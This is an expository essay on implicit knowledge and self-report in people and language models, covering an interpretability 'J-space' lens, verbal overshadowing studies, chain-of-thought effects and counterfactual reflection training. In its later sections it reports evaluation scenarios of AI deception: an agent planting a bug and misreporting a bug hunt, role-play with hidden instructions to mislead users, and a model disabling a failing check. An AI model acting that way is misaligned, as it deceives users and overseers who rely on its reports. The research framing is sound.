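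The bigger problem is that the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so we would expect changing those directions to change the words. Tests in which the model never says the concept are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space component of the unspoken step changed the answer accordingly 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of that step's representation did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers held the J-space readings fixed. The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee this result, because a direction chosen for bringing out the word "spider" need not affect the answer to a question about legs.

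The same swap can also change the answers to different kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 did at double strength. Country swaps worked most often, in 42 of 48 cases, while number-word swaps never worked at normal strength. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't match the lens vectors for number words.

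The J-space also helps explain reports of injected thoughts. When the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while Claude read the user's message, Claude didn't write the word until it reached the point in its reply where it said what it had noticed. In a run with no injection, they wrote the start of Claude's reply, which claimed that it had noticed a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which was already prominent in the J-space at a comma in the question. A false report of an injected thought can therefore draw on something already inside the model. This might also be why Qwen so often guessed "apple" in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment.

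### Using a language without naming it

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model now identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" or its equivalent appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, so the word's presence in the J-space didn't mean that the model was using it.

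The researchers made the swap only on the words of the question, so the model still had the Spanish passage to continue, as would a person who had forgotten the name of the language. The experiment shows that continuing the text doesn't depend on the reportable label, but not where else the model keeps the information or whether it needs any single record of the language.

### Counting characters to break a line

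Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text is a better counterpart to human skill. To do this, a model has to track the length of each line. Suppose earlier lines ran to about 46 characters, the current one has reached 41, and the next word is "evening". A space and seven letters would take the line to 49, so it should break before that word. Because the model reads tokens rather than characters, it must have learned roughly how long each token is and how to add the lengths. Earlier research found that language models keep such a count.

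Gurnee and colleagues used 11 short passages with three different tasks: continuing the text, saying how many characters a line had, and giving the first letter of that number. They recorded where numbers appeared among the top three words in the lens reading. Then they changed any count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

| Task | Model's output | Positions where the lens showed a number | Output after the swap |
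|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | A line break at about the right column | 0 | Same line break |
| State the count | "46" | 20 | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | "F" | More than 20 | "S" |

The pattern held across the passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly nearly every time. The letter question is the most informative because the model never writes a number in its answer but still needs the count for a further step. The count showed up at the most positions on this question.

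People writing by hand do something similar near the right-hand edge of a page. They see that a long word won't fit and start a new line without measuring the space left. If someone asked how many letters would have fitted, they would have to work it out.

But the count isn't implicit knowledge by the definition used for people, since the model can state it when asked. The model is more like a driver who changes gear without attending to it and can describe the steps afterwards than like Tolkien's mother, who couldn't give her son the rule. The researchers didn't ask how the model arrived at the count or why it breaks lines where it does. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason for caution about any answer it might give to those questions.

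The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks. When the model was only continuing the text, the lens showed no count, so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. A stronger test would have the model keep the count in its J-space while wrapping lines, and then change the count. The model might also keep the count in the J-space in a form that the lens can't read, as the failed swaps of number words suggest, although the lens could read counts from the same passages when the question required them.

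If the result holds, it helps to choose between explanations of why some knowledge goes unreported. The knowledge isn't too weak to report, because the model breaks lines in the right places. It becomes available for report only when the task calls for it, which fits the explanation that it wasn't being broadcast. But the J-space also changes the format of the count by recording it as a number word. The 2001 version of workspace theory held that broadcasting leaves information in its original form, so this is closer to Karmiloff-Smith's recoding than the theory predicted. In her account, though, recoding happens once, after a long period of mastery, while here it happens within a single reading of the text, whenever a question requires it.

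Grammatical categories behave the same way. The model continued a passage with the adjective "unacceptable" although "adjective" appeared nowhere in the lens readings. When asked what part of speech would come next, it had "adjective" in its J-space at three positions and answered correctly. The same was true of verb tense, British spelling, formality, tone and whether the next clause would be plural. Past-tense sentences also strongly activated a tense probe that ignored the J-space, while "past" ranked far down in the lens readings. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python raised "Python" in the lens readings but barely moved the probe for programming language, so the instruction changed what the model was ready to say about the code without changing how it otherwise represented it.

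### Which tasks need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is needed for in general by removing its contents while Sonnet 4.5 did 14 tasks. They deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in a narrow, medium or wide band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write.

| Nearly unaffected, even with the widest band | Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
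|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Questions with an unspoken intermediate step |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Multiple-choice questions | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

The remaining two tasks used the same school-level maths problems. Ablation harmed the model's performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could read its intermediate results in the text it had written.

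The grammar result fits the experiments on letter strings, in which people sort strings well without being able to say why. Gurnee and colleagues explain the table by a division between automatic and flexible processing. But the tasks the model still did well mostly require it to choose between options or classify something on the page, while those it did worse on require it to produce something that isn't there. This resembles the gap between recognition and recall in people, and it could explain much of the pattern in the table. The researchers admit that the division between automatic and flexible isn't always intuitive, and suggest defining "automatic" processing in a language model as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

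When the researchers removed J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models also used much less experiential language when asked to narrate their stream of consciousness. The same thing happened when the models described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space seems to support experiential language in general, so this result can't show that the models' accounts of their own experience are reports of anything.

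### Reactions that don't reach the answer

Some J-space contents concern the model's own behaviour but never appear in its reply. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then started its reply with the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" in capitals was prominent in the J-space. The model still argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases and usually just stopped in the rest. When the imposed opening was a factual error or an obviously wrong preference attributed to somebody else, the model argued for it only 3% of the time.

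This closely resembles choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they didn't make. Here, though, the researchers could look for a sign of conflict behind the explanation, and they found one. The objection was in a form the model could have reported, so the model's failure to mention it doesn't show a lack of access. "BUT" was much weaker before the model was trained as an assistant, so this training seems to have produced the reaction.

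In another test, the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept still reached the J-space on nearly every trial. Words starting with "fail" also appeared there on 93% of trials, and "damn" on 82%, up from 17% and 30% before assistant training. These words may reflect the model's failure to obey, but it almost always failed, so there were few successes for comparison. The instruction alone might produce them.

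### Workspace theory, part by part

Gurnee and colleagues modelled their tests on workspace theory and invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who did much to develop it. They call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research and accept that it makes information globally available, one of the two abilities that Dehaene earlier required of a conscious machine. They see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

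| Part of the theory | In the brain | In Claude | Dehaene and Naccache's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Specialised systems that work largely independently | No clearly separate systems | The design has no such division, but training produces a split between routine processing and a workspace |
| Workspace | Neurons with long connections, densest towards the front | A set of directions in units that also carry everything else | A real difference, but not one that decides whether machines can be conscious |
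| Broadcast | One content reaches many systems | Later blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a few attention heads relay them between positions | A close match |
| Ignition | A sudden jump to sustained activity | A blend of two inputs settles on one of them about a third of the way through | Promising, but not fully demonstrated |
| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory, by most estimates | About 25 J-lens vectors, but only one or two unrelated words per layer | Larger on paper, perhaps really a single "state of mind" |
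| Recurrence | Loops that keep activity going | None while the model computes a single token | A key difference, which depth and the writing of further tokens may partly offset |

Some of the evidence for broadcasting is causal. Switching off the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best relayed J-space contents reduced the rate at which the model reported injected concepts from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

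One test for ignition used blends of two country names as input. Early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, while later layers switched from one country to the other at a threshold. At the most ambiguous blend, individual trials mostly settled on one country. But activity outside the J-space eventually did so too, only a little later and less sharply, so the jump doesn't mark entry into the J-space as clearly as the theory predicts.

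The J-space's capacity depends on what the model has to hold. After a few animal names, the lens showed nearly the whole family of animals, including ones the model hadn't read yet. When the list changed to colours, colour words replaced the animals within a few words. Two concepts could share the J-space without interfering, but a concept and a sum interfered with each other, and the answer to the sum appeared in the J-space on 72% of trials instead of 95%.

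Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests that researchers use on people, some of which led to new experiments. One measures whether someone can deliberately avoid an answer that comes readily. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then had to name either the country described or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the workspace layers, the model could still name it but failed to avoid it about five times as often as before. Another test used lists in which the first word determined the last, so that a list starting with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space contents harmed the prediction when other words separated the two but not when they were adjacent. The people who learned letter strings relied mostly on adjacent pairs, and on this evidence a model could learn such pairs without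 its J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of a conversation, since its connections don't change as it talks. All the earlier text remains available to it, whereas people lose most of what was in the workspace a moment ago. Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the question, because the workspace theory is largely theirs, and they discussed the experiments with Anthropic during the work. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of their commentary.

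### Limits of the lens

The lens can only show concepts that have their own token. "Photosynthesis" appeared only as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens from a list of 12,700 common words, which handled such words better but tended to jump ahead to the answer. Neither lens shows how concepts relate to one another. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct belief about spiders or from a confused mix of the three ideas. This matters for dispositions, which usually involve relations, such as preferring one thing to another or doing something only under certain conditions.

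The developer studied its own models and chose the commentators, but it also released its code and made lens readings available for open models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a contribution by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. *J-Space* reproduced only the readings and changed nothing inside its model, so it doesn't test the causal claims. The article also cautions that ablating more directions or later layers can damage coherence, so the J-space can't be cleanly separated from ordinary fluency.

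The circularity is hard to remove entirely. If Claude could reason with something it had no tendency to say, the lens would miss it by design, and Gurnee and colleagues could mistake the verbal part of a workspace for the whole. They note that people keep images and planned movements in mind as well as words, and predict that a model able to generate images might have a visual part to its workspace. The lens may already be missing something, since in some layers the feature directions most closely aligned with the J-space were amplified even more than the J-lens vectors.

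### From a disposition to something reportable

Everything in the J-space is momentary. It belongs to one position in one text, and a new conversation starts without it. A learned disposition stays in the weights whether or not anything is using it. For a disposition to produce an accurate report of itself, several things have to happen:

1. The question has to produce activations that depend on the disposition.
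2. Those activations have to represent the disposition in a form close to words.
3. That representation has to enter the J-space while the model prepares its answer.
4. The answer has to draw on it, and not on general knowledge of how such models behave.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. They have shown that the question a model is asked makes a difference, but they asked about properties of the text in front of the model, such as a line's length or a passage's language, which it had to compute anyway. There is no similar guarantee that a model asked about risk will compute its own tendency to take risks.

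Some dispositions may need little help to become reportable. According to Wang and colleagues, training a model on risky choices pushes its activations towards an existing concept of risk in every context. The push would be present even when someone asks the model about itself, so the disposition would already be close to reportable. An arbitrary set of preferences is harder to report, since the model has to turn its leanings on five attributes into five numbers. It may help if the preferences appear early in the network, as they do in the models that reported accurately in Atkinson and colleagues' study.

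The recipe model's habit is harder to report in this way. Agarwal's training made the model less likely to write "garlic". The J-space, as Gurnee and colleagues define it, excludes negative weights, so it cannot include a push away from "garlic". To report the ban, the model would have to represent garlic as something it avoids, but it could leave garlic out without representing it at all.

The experiment on avoiding "France" suggests a way to test whether the recipe model has a ban on garlic in its J-space. Claude needed the concept in its J-space to avoid an answer on instruction. If the recipe model leaves out garlic in a similar way, "garlic" should appear in the lens readings while it writes a recipe, and removing the concept from its J-space should bring garlic back into its recipes. If neither happens, the model has probably just become less likely to write the word, and its J-space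 contains no ban for it to report.

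## When putting a skill into words harms or helps it

Describing what we know can change that knowledge, though researchers who ask people for such descriptions usually assume it doesn't. For example, people who describe a face may then have more trouble recognising it. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing, where describing something known in a non-verbal form can make performance worse. Explaining something can also make people better at it, and language models show rough counterparts of both effects.

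### Describing a bank robber

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Some spent the next five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did something unrelated. Everyone then tried to pick him out of eight photographs. Those who had described him succeeded less often, even though trying to remember something usually makes it easier to remember later.

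Two of the experiments differed only in when people described the robber. In one, they described him straight after the video, then did another task for 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. In the other, they did the 20-minute task first and described him just before seeing the photographs. In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna and colleagues (2014) organised repeats of both experiments in many laboratories, with the plans registered in advance.

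| Experiment | Picked the robber without describing him | Picked him after describing him | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, described at once | 71% | 49% | 22 |
| 1990, described after 20 minutes | 64% | 38% | 26 |
| 2014, described at once | 55% | 51% | 4 |
| 2014, described after 20 minutes | – | – | 16 |

The effect of a late description held up fairly well, but the effect of an immediate one nearly vanished. Of the 31 laboratories that tested immediate descriptions, ten found that describing the robber helped and three found no difference.

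People write the late description from an older memory than they use for the early one, and they take the test straight afterwards. There is some evidence that the age of the memory matters. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, found that as the delay grew, a smaller share of the features in people's descriptions would single out the robber rather than fit many men.

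### Worse memory or more caution

Every set of photographs in the 1990 and 2014 experiments included the robber. A person who had struggled to describe him might have lost confidence and picked nobody, even if she remembered him as well as before. To rule this out, researchers also need to show people photographs without the robber and count how often they pick an innocent man.

Suppose the witness sees a single photograph. Let $H$ be the share of witnesses who say yes to the robber and $F$ the share who say yes to an innocent man. A standard measure of how well they can tell the two apart is

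$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns each share into a position on the normal curve. With invented numbers, if 50% of witnesses say yes to the robber and 10% to the innocent man, $d'$ is about 1.3. If describing him only made them more cautious, the shares might fall to 36% and 5%. They would pick out the robber much less often, but $d'$ would still be about 1.3.

Wilson and colleagues ran the test with six photographs and with one. People who described the robber immediately could tell him from innocent men as well as people who didn't describe him. In the first experiment, with 717 students, those who described him picked him 52% of the time and a given innocent man 9% of the time, compared with 49% and 11% for those who didn't. Describing him after 20 minutes made people worse at telling him apart, so greater caution about picking anyone can't fully explain the effect of a late description.

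### Wine, mushrooms, putting and jam

*Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews studies that found the same effect with colours, voices, music and other things that are hard to describe. Schooler discovered the effect, so the review is not neutral, but it cites a 2001 meta-analysis of the face studies that found a small average effect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12.

Joseph Melcher and Schooler's 1996 wine study is the most useful for understanding skills. People tasted a wine, either described it or did something else, and then tried to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in people who drank wine regularly but had no training in it. It didn't affect trained experts, who had words for what they tasted, or people who didn't drink wine, who probably tasted less detail.

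These groups could have differed in other ways, so in 2004 the same researchers assigned people to different kinds of training in recognising mushrooms. Describing a mushroom tended to harm recognition among people who had practised telling mushrooms apart by eye, and to help it among those who had learned concepts for classifying them.

Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson found a similar pattern in golf in 2008. Golfers putted until they reached a set standard, then either described their putting or did an unrelated verbal task, and then had to reach the standard again. Describing their putting made this harder for the more skilled golfers but not for the less skilled ones. Since wine experts weren't harmed, the harm is more likely to come from a gap between what people can do and what they can say than from expertise alone. Wine training teaches a vocabulary, whereas Beilock and Carr found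 that experienced golfers remember little about the putts they have just made.

Giving reasons can also change what people choose. In 1991 Schooler and Timothy Wilson asked people to taste strawberry jams, and had some of them list and analyse their reasons for liking or disliking each one. Those people's ratings agreed less with expert tasters' ratings. A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues is more convincing because it measured people's own satisfaction, and it isn't obvious that people ought to agree with experts about jam. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first thought about their reasons were less satisfied with their poster three weeks later. If people mostly guess why they like things, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, they may end up preferring whatever is easiest to justify.

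Schooler and colleagues found in 1993 that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, which need a sudden change of approach, but not at problems they could solve step by step. This limits Ericsson and Simon's claim that thinking aloud mostly just slows people down.

### What the description does

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler first proposed that people confuse their memory of a face with their memory of the words they used to describe it. If so, a poor description should do more damage. Two experiments give this some support. In one, describing a face harmed recognition most when people had to fill 25 lines, even if they were guessing. In the other, people who gave longer, more elaborate descriptions made more mistakes in them, and those mistakes predicted worse recognition.

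But many studies have found no link between how well people describe a face and how well they recognise it. Describing one thing can also harm memory for another. People who saw a man's face and a woman's face and described only one of them became worse at recognising both, and people who described a car became worse at recognising a face. In another experiment, people saw 13 faces and described only the last, and their memory for the other 12 suffered. They hadn't described those 12 faces, so bad descriptions of them can't be the cause.

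These results fit better with the idea that describing something shifts people into a different way of processing, which they then carry into the test. Someone who has just described a nose, a chin and a hairline may keep comparing faces feature by feature, when she would normally recognise them as wholes. This account less easily explains why describing the wine didn't harm the wine experts' performance, unless their training had taught them a way of describing wine that suits the task. Both processes could be at work, and caution could also play a part in some cases.

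Describing a picture doesn't seem to erase the original memory of it. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino describe a 1990 experiment in which limiting the time people had to recognise the picture reduced the harm. We would expect this if people retrieve an accurate visual memory before a version distorted by words. *When do words hurt?* reports that changing the demands of the final test can weaken or reverse the effect. Overshadowing is therefore good evidence that people can hold one piece of knowledge in two formats, and that the format closer to speech can be less accurate.

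### When explaining helps

Describing something out loud often helps. In a 1994 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, 13- and 14-year-olds read a text about blood circulation. Those prompted to explain each line to themselves learned more than those who read the text twice. Deliberation also helps with questions that people tend to get wrong when they answer quickly.

Explaining seems to help partly by making people look for simple, general patterns. This is an advantage when a pattern covers every case, but it can harm learning when there are exceptions. When Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and Bob Rehder gave people categories with arbitrary exceptions, those who had to explain the categories learned more slowly and made more mistakes.

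### Chain of thought on tasks that thinking spoils

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. It usually helps with mathematics and logic. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether it would harm models on tasks where thinking in words harms people. They picked six such tasks from psychology and compared models answering at once with models reasoning first. A selection of results:

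| Task | Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Matching a face | GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Learning labels with exceptions (passes needed) | GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spotting a contradiction | GPT-4o | 53.2% | 93.9% |
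| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% | 68.2% |
| Judging how far to fill a cup | GPT-4o | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four flats | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | 95% |

Each prompt in the grammar task listed 15 strings and asked whether a new one belonged with them. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that always reasoned before answering, got 57.7% right on a sample of the problems, against 94.0% for GPT-4o answering at once. This is the study's headline result, but it compares two different models, so the drop in GPT-4o's own accuracy when it reasoned first is better evidence. The forbidden strings differed from permitted ones by a single letter, so a model could often have spotted them from unfamiliar letter pairs without working out any rules.

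The drop in the models' performance is clearer than the human effect it was supposed to mirror. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that only some studies found that looking for rules makes people perform worse, and in Perruchet and Pacteau's experiment the instruction to look for rules made little difference.

In the face task, a model saw a face and then picked the same person from five pictures. All five people matched on race, gender, age group, eye colour and three features of their hair, so describing only those features could not identify the right picture. All six models did worse when they reasoned first, though one of the drops could have been chance. A model that writes "a young woman with long brown hair" has the same problem as a witness whose description fits many people.

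The third task used lists of ten vehicles, each with a hidden label. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified each vehicle. After every guess, the model was given the right answer, which stayed in its prompt. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, it usually got every label right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned first, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature and ignoring the exceptions. Firmly telling the model to match licence plates removed the gap, so it had been using the wrong method rather than lacking the information.

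A chain of thought can't damage a model's memory of the picture or the strings, because they are still in the prompt and the weights don't change. This rules out the replacement account for models, at least in its literal form. But the chain of thought adds text that influences everything the model writes next, so something like the shift in processing, or the competition between two versions that Brandimonte and colleagues describe, is still possible.

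### Where the parallel failed

On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently hurt the models' performance. People who explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. With reasoning, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B became far better at noticing such contradictions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, the two models that did best without reasoning, mostly got worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that models can draw on the formal logic in their training data, while the human participants were chosen because they did not know any.

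People do better on the cup task if they imagine tilting the cup than if they think in words. Models had no such movement to imagine, and reasoning made no significant difference to their performance. In the flat-hunting task, people saw 48 facts for four seconds each and chose worse after deliberating. The models could reread all the facts and add up the pros and cons, and most chose better after reasoning. Llama often failed to give any answer after reasoning, so its score fell sharply.

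These explanations are sensible, but Liu and colleagues did not test them separately, and they note that the changes they made to turn the tasks into prompts might also explain the mismatch. To check whether human failures are a good guide to model failures, they compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set showed as large an average drop. That is impressive, but the 50 results come from only six tasks, three of which account for the effect.

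### Newer reasoning models

The models in that study are old, and later models have had much more training in reasoning. On 1,037 questions from past law school admission tests, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that reasoning corrected 38 of GPT-5's wrong answers and made three of its right answers wrong. For Claude Opus 4, it corrected 33 and made seven wrong. Opus 4's gain came almost entirely from the logic questions rather than reading comprehension.

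Reasoning can still hurt performance on other tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B got 89.9% right without reasoning and 81.9% with it. Reasoning made no difference to Gemma 4 31B, and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two of the tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning helped models work out what a speaker really meant, but made them do worse on some trick questions where their first answer had been right.

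*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe. Models that reasoned for longer were more often wrong. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the errors, so longer reasoning seems to cause some of them, though hard questions may also lead to longer reasoning.

Sometimes the effect of reasoning depends on the question format. If someone says "some of the guests left", people usually take it to mean that not all of them did, though the sentence is literally true even if they all left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that reasoning often pushed models towards the literal reading. With yes-or-no questions, however, it pushed the Claude models towards the everyday reading. With three options, it pushed Claude Sonnet towards the literal reading and had little effect on Claude Opus.

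Apsel and Jones tested models for implicit bias to see whether the harm from reasoning that Liu and colleagues found on letter strings extended to word associations. Reasoning weakened only the social associations in the models it affected, so it doesn't seem to cause a general shift away from learned patterns.

The newer studies suggest that reasoning helps most when the answer follows from steps the model can write down. They used different tasks from Liu and colleagues, so they don't show whether the large drops on letter strings and faces would recur. Together, the studies don't establish a rule for when reasoning will hurt a current model.

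### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

A chain of thought affects one answer. Training a model to say certain things changes its weights, and so might change its behaviour in conversations where it never says them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. If the model reasons with concepts that it is poised to put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. The method, counterfactual reflection training, works like this:

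1. Let the model work on 10,000 tasks and stop each one at a random point.
2. Insert a question that asks it to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do now would be.
3. Have the model write a reply while it can see 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave.
4. Remove the principles and fine-tune the model to give that reply, without training it on any other part of the task.

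The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model reported on a long bug hunt in which the agent had found nothing and planted a bug itself. In the other, it played a role, such as a medical consultant, with hidden instructions to mislead the user. Another model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully deceptive). The researchers also repeated both tests after removing from the J-space the words about ethics and reflection that training had made more prominent.

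| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Planted bug, words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions, words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bug, removing the words undid nearly all of the improvement. The evidence from the hidden instructions is weaker. Removing the words made both the trained and untrained models more deceptive, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the training's effect there must have come from something other than the words.

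The training may also have had a more general effect than the theory suggests. If narrow training on bad answers can cause emergent misalignment, training on thousands of conscientious reflections might make a model more honest in general, whether or not the reflections came at the right moment. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks would help separate these explanations. Some training examples also resembled the test. In one, the model had disabled part of a program to silence a failing check, and the reflection described this as deceptive.

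Even so, the result reverses the usual direction of influence. Betley's models learned to take risks and could then say that they were risk-takers, whereas Claude Haiku learned to talk about honesty and then behaved more honestly. Both results could occur because training pushes the model towards a concept that its words and actions both draw on. Agarwal's recipe training also changed behaviour, but by making the model less likely to write "garlic", which left it with fewer of the words it needed for a report.

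Whether putting a skill into words harms or helps it also seems to depend on how well the words fit the task. "Honest" captures most of what matters in a progress report, but "long brown hair" captures little of what distinguishes one face from another. A chain of thought about faces makes the model rely on such poor descriptions, whereas reflection training teaches it a concept it can use without writing anything.

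An accurate self-report is harder to interpret when learning to give it may have helped make it true. If a developer trains a model to say that it is honest and later finds that it is, the training may have contributed to its honesty, and the model may not have discovered that honesty by looking inward.

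## Structural differences between human implicit learning and model self-report

When Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained to reflect on honesty, researchers could measure the effect by comparing the model before and after training. Psychologists have never had that kind of control over a person. This and several other differences between people and language models bear on the claim that whatever prevents people from reporting what they have learned is also present in models, which is one step in the argument from analogy.

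### One set of weights and one output

In people, the brain areas that handle language are separate from those that handle much of what people talk about. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reviews brain-imaging studies and evidence from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and concludes that the language areas don't support non-linguistic tasks. The separate memory systems inferred from amnesia would be another division.

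A transformer uses one set of weights to make a risky choice and to write "I take risks". This rules out the most literal version of the separate-store explanation, but a model could still use different parts of its weights to do something and to describe it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports that models represent a sum such as "56 × 76 = 4256" and the instructions for working it out in different regions of their internal space, and argues that this stops the instructions from guiding the calculation. That doesn't follow, since we would expect a model to represent instructions and sums differently because they are different kinds of text. Atkinson and colleagues have better evidence, because the models that reported poorly in their study relied on one layer for choosing and an earlier one for reporting. The analogy is therefore weaker if people can't describe their skills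 because of separate brain systems, but it still holds if the cause is a looser division of labour.

People also act and explain by different means. A cyclist balances with her muscles, so learning to balance doesn't make it harder for her to say "handlebars". A language model acts and explains by writing words, so training that changes its actions can also change the words available for its reports, as the recipe training did with "garlic". When Agarwal tried to limit the ban to the model's own cooking, the model's score for leaving the ingredients out tended to fall when its score for including them in a chef's dishes rose (a correlation of about −0.85), and neither score stabilized.

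A shared output can also make reporting easier, as when a single shift towards the concept of risk changes both a model's choices and its self-description. People have no close counterpart to either effect, so neither the recipe model's failure nor the risk-taking model's success is good evidence about whether models have a human-like limit.

### Having the words first

Children use "a" and "the" correctly for years before they can explain the difference. Language models usually learn in the other order, because they are trained on descriptions of most human policies before fine-tuning teaches them to follow one. We should therefore expect a model to report a policy with a familiar name more easily than a child reports a rule of grammar.

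Having read so much also makes it easier for a model to guess. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of a model's measurable behaviour is specific to it:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r$ were 0.6 and $c$ were 0.9, the share would be 56%. The measured share was about 4% on a test of which academic subjects models find hard, and about 97% on tests of whether agents follow policies. When the share is as low as 4%, a model could describe itself accurately by describing AI systems in general.

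The inference from people to models is better supported for policies without names, such as random preferences among washing machines, which most of Atkinson's models couldn't report.

### No memory of being trained

A participant in a grammar experiment remembers studying the strings and can use those memories when asked what she learned, but a fine-tuned model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its training. It is closer to H.M., who improved at tracing a star without remembering that he had practised.

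By that comparison, a model should have very little information to draw on when asked about its habits. GPT-4o nevertheless described its trained preferences fairly well, so the information must have come from its weights. A model's accurate report is therefore stronger evidence that the learned disposition itself is reportable than the same report from a healthy person, who may remember what she did. This difference weakens the inference from human limits to model limits, because models sometimes report accurately without a source of information that people can use.

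### Asking repeatedly and training the answers

Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions in fresh conversations, which avoids the noisy tests that make some aware people look unaware. But the answers can still depend on a feature that all the questions share, such as the chat template, a set of markers showing who is speaking. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight small open models with and without the template. With it, 53% of their answers to questions about themselves contained disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% claimed feelings or other experiences. Without it, 36% contained disclaimers and 15% claimed experiences. Answers collected in one format could therefore agree closely and still misrepresent what the model would say in another.

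People's answers, like models' answers, depend on how the questions are asked. Researchers can restart a model and try a different approach, but psychologists can't erase a person's first interview. Being able to start over improves the tests of models, but it doesn't make models any more or less like people.

Researchers can also train a model's reports against the states they describe. Geiping compares his experiments with proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. People can check that sense by looking, but they have no comparable way to check their reports of their own reasons. Each training step changed the states that Geiping's models were learning to report, so answers stored in advance would have described an earlier version of the model. He instead took the correct answer from the same computation he was grading.

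By the end of training, many of the correct answers had changed, and the models mostly gave the current ones. But when rounding errors decided between two nearly tied experts, the models could only guess which of the two had been chosen.

People and models don't normally get this kind of feedback in training, so the comparison still applies to models trained in the usual way, but it is a poor guide to what models could learn to report.

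### Model size

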